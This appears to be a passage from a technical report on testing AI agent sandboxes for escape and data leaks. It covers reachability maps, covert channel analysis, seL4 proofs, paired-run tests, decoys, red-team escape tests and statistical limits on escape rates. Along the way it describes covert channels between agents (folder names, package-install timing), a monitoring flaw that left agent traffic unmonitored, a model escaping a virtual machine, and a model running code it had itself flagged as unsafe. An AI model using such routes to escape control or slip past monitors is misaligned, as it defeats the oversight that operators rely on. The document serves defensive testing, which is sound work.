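CaMeL and similar systems enforce their rules only on actions that pass through their interpreters. An organisation that uses one still has to look for ways around it, as it would with an ordinary sandbox. It can study the design for possible routes, or run the system and see whether anything gets out.

### Mapping what an agent can reach

A reachability map lists every service an agent may contact, then everything those services may contact, and so on until nothing new appears. Suppose a company's finance agent works with these systems:

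| System | May contact |
|---|---|
| Agent | Report builder, package server |
| Report builder | Payroll database |
| Package server | Internet |
| Payroll database | Nothing |
| Internet | Nothing inside the company |

The search starts from the agent and follows the links:

```
start:     agent
1 step:    report builder, package server
2 steps:   payroll database, internet
3 steps:   nothing new
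```

The agent's permissions cover two services, but it may be able to reach all four other systems. Salary data could reach the agent through the report builder and leave through the package server. Cutting the package server's link to the internet would close that route out without affecting the agent's reports.

A computer can search thousands of systems this way in moments, but someone first has to find the links between them. Five systems have 20 possible links (5 × 4), and 200 have 39,800. Using a script to try each connection from each machine is more reliable than reading the firewall rules, which may not match what the network does.

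The map can make the danger look greater than it is. If the report builder gives out only monthly totals, the agent can't use it to read one person's salary. But that limit holds only while the report builder works as intended, and OpenAI relied on a similar limit in its package server. A cautious tester therefore assumes that the agent can take over any service it can contact.

The map also misses any system nobody lists, such as the resolver that let data out of Amazon's code sandbox, and any messages two agents leave for each other on the package server. Both agents contact the server, but it contacts neither, so a search that starts from one agent never reaches the other.

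### When agents can change permissions

The map assumes that the links stay the same, but an agent that can create an access token, start another agent or share a folder can add links while it works. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no single program can work out, for every permission system, whether such changes could eventually give someone a particular right.

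They represent permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, where each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example:

```
share(owner, friend, file):
    if owner owns file:
        give friend the right to read file
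```

A system is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. Before checking for safety, the analyst excludes trusted users who could grant the right but won't.

To prove this, Harrison and colleagues built a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Rows of the table stand for cells of the machine's memory, rights stand for the symbols in them, and each command carries out one step. A particular right appears in a new cell of the table only if the machine reaches its final state. So a procedure that could decide safety for every permission system could also decide whether any given program reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

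Many individual systems can still be checked, and some restricted kinds always can:

- If every command performs only one operation, a program can decide safety. This is too restrictive for most real systems, because creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is.
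- If no command can create users or objects, a program can decide safety but may take impractically long. With 10 agents, 20 files and three rights, each of 600 entries is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible tables.
- In a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

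An organisation can avoid the hard cases by not letting agents create accounts, issue tokens or grant rights. The permissions then stay fixed while an agent works, and a reachability map is enough to trace them. But a person has to step in whenever the agent needs to share a file with someone new. Even a system that is safe in this sense can leak data through routes the permissions table doesn't record, such as how long a server takes to reply.

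### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer (1983), in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, describes a way to find messages like those the two agents leave on the package server. The analyst makes a row for each property of a shared resource and a column for each operation, then marks whether the operation reveals the property (R, for reference) or changes it (M, for modify). A simplified matrix for a package server might be:

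| Property | Upload file | Create folder | List folders | Install package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | M | | | R |
| Folder names | | M | R | |
| Which packages are in storage | | | | R, M |

Any row with both letters may be a channel. A company could close the first by blocking uploads, but agents could still write messages in folder names, as OpenAI's agents did. The last row is a timing channel. One agent either installs an obscure package or doesn't, and another agent later installs the same package and learns one bit from whether it arrives quickly.

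The analyst must also add indirect references. In Kemmerer's example, a login command reads the password file and changes the record of who is logged in. Any command that reads this record might reveal something about passwords, so the analyst also puts an R for the password file in that command's column. The analyst repeats this step until there is nothing left to add.

Many of the resulting candidates are harmless because the two parties already have permission to communicate, the information is useless, or only the sender can see the change. In Kemmerer's main example, a small file system with eight operations, two properties remained as possible storage channels. One was the list of programs that have a file open. A program with permission only to read the file can signal a 1 by opening it, because another program with permission only to write then fails to lock it.

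Kemmerer says the method increases confidence but does not guarantee that the analyst finds every channel. A matrix based on a written description can miss details of the code, such as a list's maximum length, and the error when the list fills up is another signal. *Detecting Covert Channels*, lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, states that the method works for storage channels but not timing channels. Kemmerer did use it on a timing channel, but the matrix identified only the shared property, and Kemmerer had to work out how a program could signal with it.

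A column labelled "run a command" would be useless for an agent with a shell, because a command can do almost anything. The columns have to be the functions of each shared service and the requests that programs can make to the operating system.

### How fast a leak may be

Some channels are impractical to close, so Kemmerer recommends measuring how many bits per second each can carry. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, suggests thresholds for these rates in its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The last two columns below apply the thresholds to a 16-character password and a one-gigabyte database.

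| Rate | Guideline | Password | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | Anything faster is "high" | 1.3 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 1 bit a second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 2 minutes | 250 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Record the use of anything faster, where possible | 21 minutes | 2,500 years |

The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The people who set it thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if secrets could leak as fast as its normal output.

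By these standards, BeyondTrust's channel through name lookups was very fast. It could carry 3,600 bits a second at ten lookups a second, and 6 bits a second even at one lookup a minute. Because the thresholds apply to one channel at a time, many agents could exceed them together.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The matrix depends on an analyst noticing each shared property. A mathematical proof can instead cover everything a precise model of the system contains. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved a form of noninterference for seL4, a small kernel that can divide a computer into partitions. If an administrator configures the kernel correctly, one partition can learn about another only through connections the administrator allowed. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer has checked every step.

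Work on the proof also uncovered channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. One channel arose because the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting its reference can depend on whether another partition still has one. The team closed this channel by requiring that a spare copy of every such reference be kept where no partition can reach it.

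The proof took about 51 person-months and built on an earlier proof of the kernel's correctness that took about 25 person-years. It assumes that the hardware, compiler and start-up code work correctly. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) also explains that the method has no concept of time, so it can't support any claim about timing channels. For example, one partition might learn something about another from how quickly the processor's shared cache responds.

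*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work towards closing this gap. Trustworthy Systems, the seL4 research group, says on its *Time Protection* project page that complete protection is impossible on present hardware. The group is developing a processor instruction with ETH Zurich that clears shared state between partitions, and is still working on the proof.

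A company could put an agent in one seL4 partition and payroll data in another. If its assumptions hold, seL4's information-flow proof would rule out kernel storage channels between the two partitions. If the company also let the agent contact a package server elsewhere, the proof would not cover what that server does with the agent's requests.

### Runs that differ only in the secret

A tester can also look for leaks without knowing the route. They run the agent on two versions of a task that differ only in the secret, then compare everything an outsider could observe, including web requests, name lookups, message sizes, response times and charges. This test applies a principle from Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics: if one process gets any different result because of what another process did, there is a channel between them.

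Language models are partly random, so one run with each version of the data isn't enough. Suppose a travel agent's private calendar contains a confidential trip in one version and a dentist's appointment in the other. In 200 runs of each, the agent contacts an airline's website 120 times with the trip and 80 times without it. If the calendar made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur less than once in 10,000 such experiments. With 20 runs of each and counts of 12 and 8, a gap at least that large would occur in about 27% of experiments.

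The tester should alternate runs of the two versions so that a busy server or a changed web page affects both equally. If the tester compares 1,000 measurements at a one-in-a-hundred threshold, about ten would look suspicious by chance, so the tester has to repeat those on new runs. The audits of shared prompt caches compared response times in the same way.

This method can find routes that are missing from every map and matrix, but only if the chosen secrets trigger them. For example, an agent that behaves differently only for salaries above 100,000 would pass a test that compares 50,000 with 60,000. The tester also has to record the outputs where a difference would appear, and the test can miss a channel that the agent has no reason to use.

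To test the boundary more directly, the tester can give the agent a secret 0 or 1 and tell it to signal the value to a receiver outside. If the receiver guesses correctly 75% of the time, each run carries

> 1 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

At that rate, sending a 16-character password (128 bits) would take at least 680 runs. Errors slow a channel but don't close it. Multicians describes a demonstration on Multics in which words typed in one process appeared in another a little later, with an occasional X in place of a letter that didn't get through.

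### Decoy records and credentials

Paired runs happen before a system goes into use. Afterwards, an organisation can watch for leaks by planting decoys, which are invented records or credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A decoy might be a record for a customer with a unique name, or a password that opens nothing but sends an alert when someone tries it. Training-data canaries use a similar idea to test what a model has memorised.

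If a decoy record, such as an invented customer, turns up on an outside website, the data has leaked, even if nobody knows how. Putting a different decoy in each folder shows which folder the data came from, and giving each agent its own set of decoys helps identify the agent involved.

Decoys work best against bulk copying. If ten of 10,000 records are decoys and an agent leaks half the records at random, the chance that it takes at least one decoy is

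> 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

If the agent leaks only 50 records, the chance that they include a decoy is about 5%, and with 100 decoys it would be about 40%. An agent that looks for one particular customer will probably never touch a decoy. Decoys can also go unnoticed if the agent rewords the data or if the organisation can't see where the data ends up. A false credential avoids the need to see where the data ends up because the alert comes from the organisation's own login system, but only if someone tries the credential there.

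### Attacks inside the real configuration

A capable agent with instructions to escape can combine weaknesses in ways the other methods don't try. This test agent should have the same permissions, services and network rules as the working agent. The tester should replace restricted data with decoys and provide an outside server as the target, so a successful escape harms nobody. SandboxEscapeBench also runs its tests inside an outer sandbox, but the outer sandbox must not block the routes the tester wants to examine.

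A replica can differ from the real system in important ways. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from METR's review of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

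The attacker should also come from outside the team that built the defence. In Rashidi's survey, every paper on isolation or access control reported results against attacks its own authors had built. Rashidi reports that independent entrants demonstrated flaws in three commercial products, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for new security flaws. The rules excluded attacks that needed permissions to be switched off. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, although several attempts on Codex and Claude Code used flaws the vendors already knew about.

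Conventional penetration tests, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's consent, have found similar problems. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on commercial agent products. One product fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub, and the other let customers build their own agents. Both products gave the testers control of a container with open access to the internet.

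| Product | What its developers assumed | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixer | A user who tags a bug report consents to everything the agent does | A report could contain instructions hidden from the user |
| Bug fixer | A list of approved commands was a sufficient limit | Some approved commands could start forbidden ones |
| Bug fixer | Existing cloud security and monitoring were enough | Monitoring ignored the attack because it came from a trusted internal service |
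| Agent builder | Customers would add safeguards before real use | Files from one session remained available in later ones |

An outsider who could only submit a bug report could use the first product to reach copies of other customers' code. A reachability map would have included the link between the container and the storage that held those copies. In the second product, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging page also let users run code without going through the model.

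Two products can't show how common these faults are, and the systems may have changed since 2025. The monitoring failure is still a useful warning, because the developers had moved an agent into infrastructure that had been adequate for ordinary programs. An attack test should therefore measure whether and how quickly staff notice an escape.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose 300 test runs produce no escapes. If each run independently has a probability p of escape, then

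> P(no escapes in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent's escape rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. A test of 300 runs with no escapes therefore gives an upper limit of 1% on the escape rate, with 95% confidence. For n runs with no escapes, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Escapes that rate would cause in 10,000 runs |
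|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For very small samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July 2026, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Even if those attempts were independent, three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

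*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a test detects only a fraction d of escapes, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). If the test misses half of all escapes, 300 apparently clean runs could still mean an escape rate as high as 2%.

### Why agents' runs are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that each run is a separate trial under the same conditions as real use. Agents that share discoveries break this assumption. If 300 agents work in ten groups of 30, and each group shares a message board, the test may be closer to ten trials than to 300. The exact limit for ten trials with no escapes is 26%. In real use, one agent's success could also let out the other 29 in its group.

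Longer runs also give an agent more chances. Suppose 300 clean one-hour runs limit the escape rate to 1% an hour. If the rate stayed constant, a 12-hour run could still have an escape probability of

> 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

The true figure could be higher, because some escapes need a minimum amount of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber worked for about 12 hours on its final escape from a virtual machine, so one-hour runs might have missed it however many times the tester repeated them.

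A stronger model needs its own test because it may escape a sandbox that a weaker model did not. On SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed at difficulty level 4, but Claude Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded there.

Changes to the system raise the same problem. If a company runs 50 tests a week and changes its configuration every Monday, it has only 50 clean runs on the current version by the end of each week, which cannot rule out a breach rate of up to about 6%. Pooling a year's 2,600 runs would lower that limit to about 0.1%, but the figure would be misleading if any change had opened a route. The company can run more tests after changes to network rules, credentials or shared services than after a change to a spelling dictionary.

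### Outside assessors

Charnock and colleagues propose that AI developers let outside assessors test the sandboxes they use. Assessors would tell capable models to try to escape, and check whether a model that took over a supporting service, such as a package server, could reach the internet. They would also check whether agents can obtain credentials their tasks don't require. In an embedded assessment, the assessors usually work at the developer's offices and have access similar to that of its staff.

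The existing examples are narrower than this proposal. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that it did not detect calls made by agents that other agents had started. METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI to investigate an incident that had already happened. They planned two days on site but spent six, and the analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI models' time.

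Charnock and colleagues discuss why developers might resist letting assessors in. Assessors could learn trade secrets, and a court could order them to hand over damaging findings. While participation is voluntary, a company that takes part also accepts legal and reputational risks that its competitors avoid. Supervised workspaces and limits on when assessors may join a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets. The other risks are harder to remove, because the assessment has little value unless assessors can publish bad news.

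Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every three months, because developers' systems change so often. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that developers' published safety documents describe sandboxes and lists of approved commands but don't name who is responsible for the policies these controls enforce. Reviewers who check each change separately may miss the combined effect of many changes. An assessor could look for this by comparing the current reachability map with the previous quarter's and asking who approved each new link.
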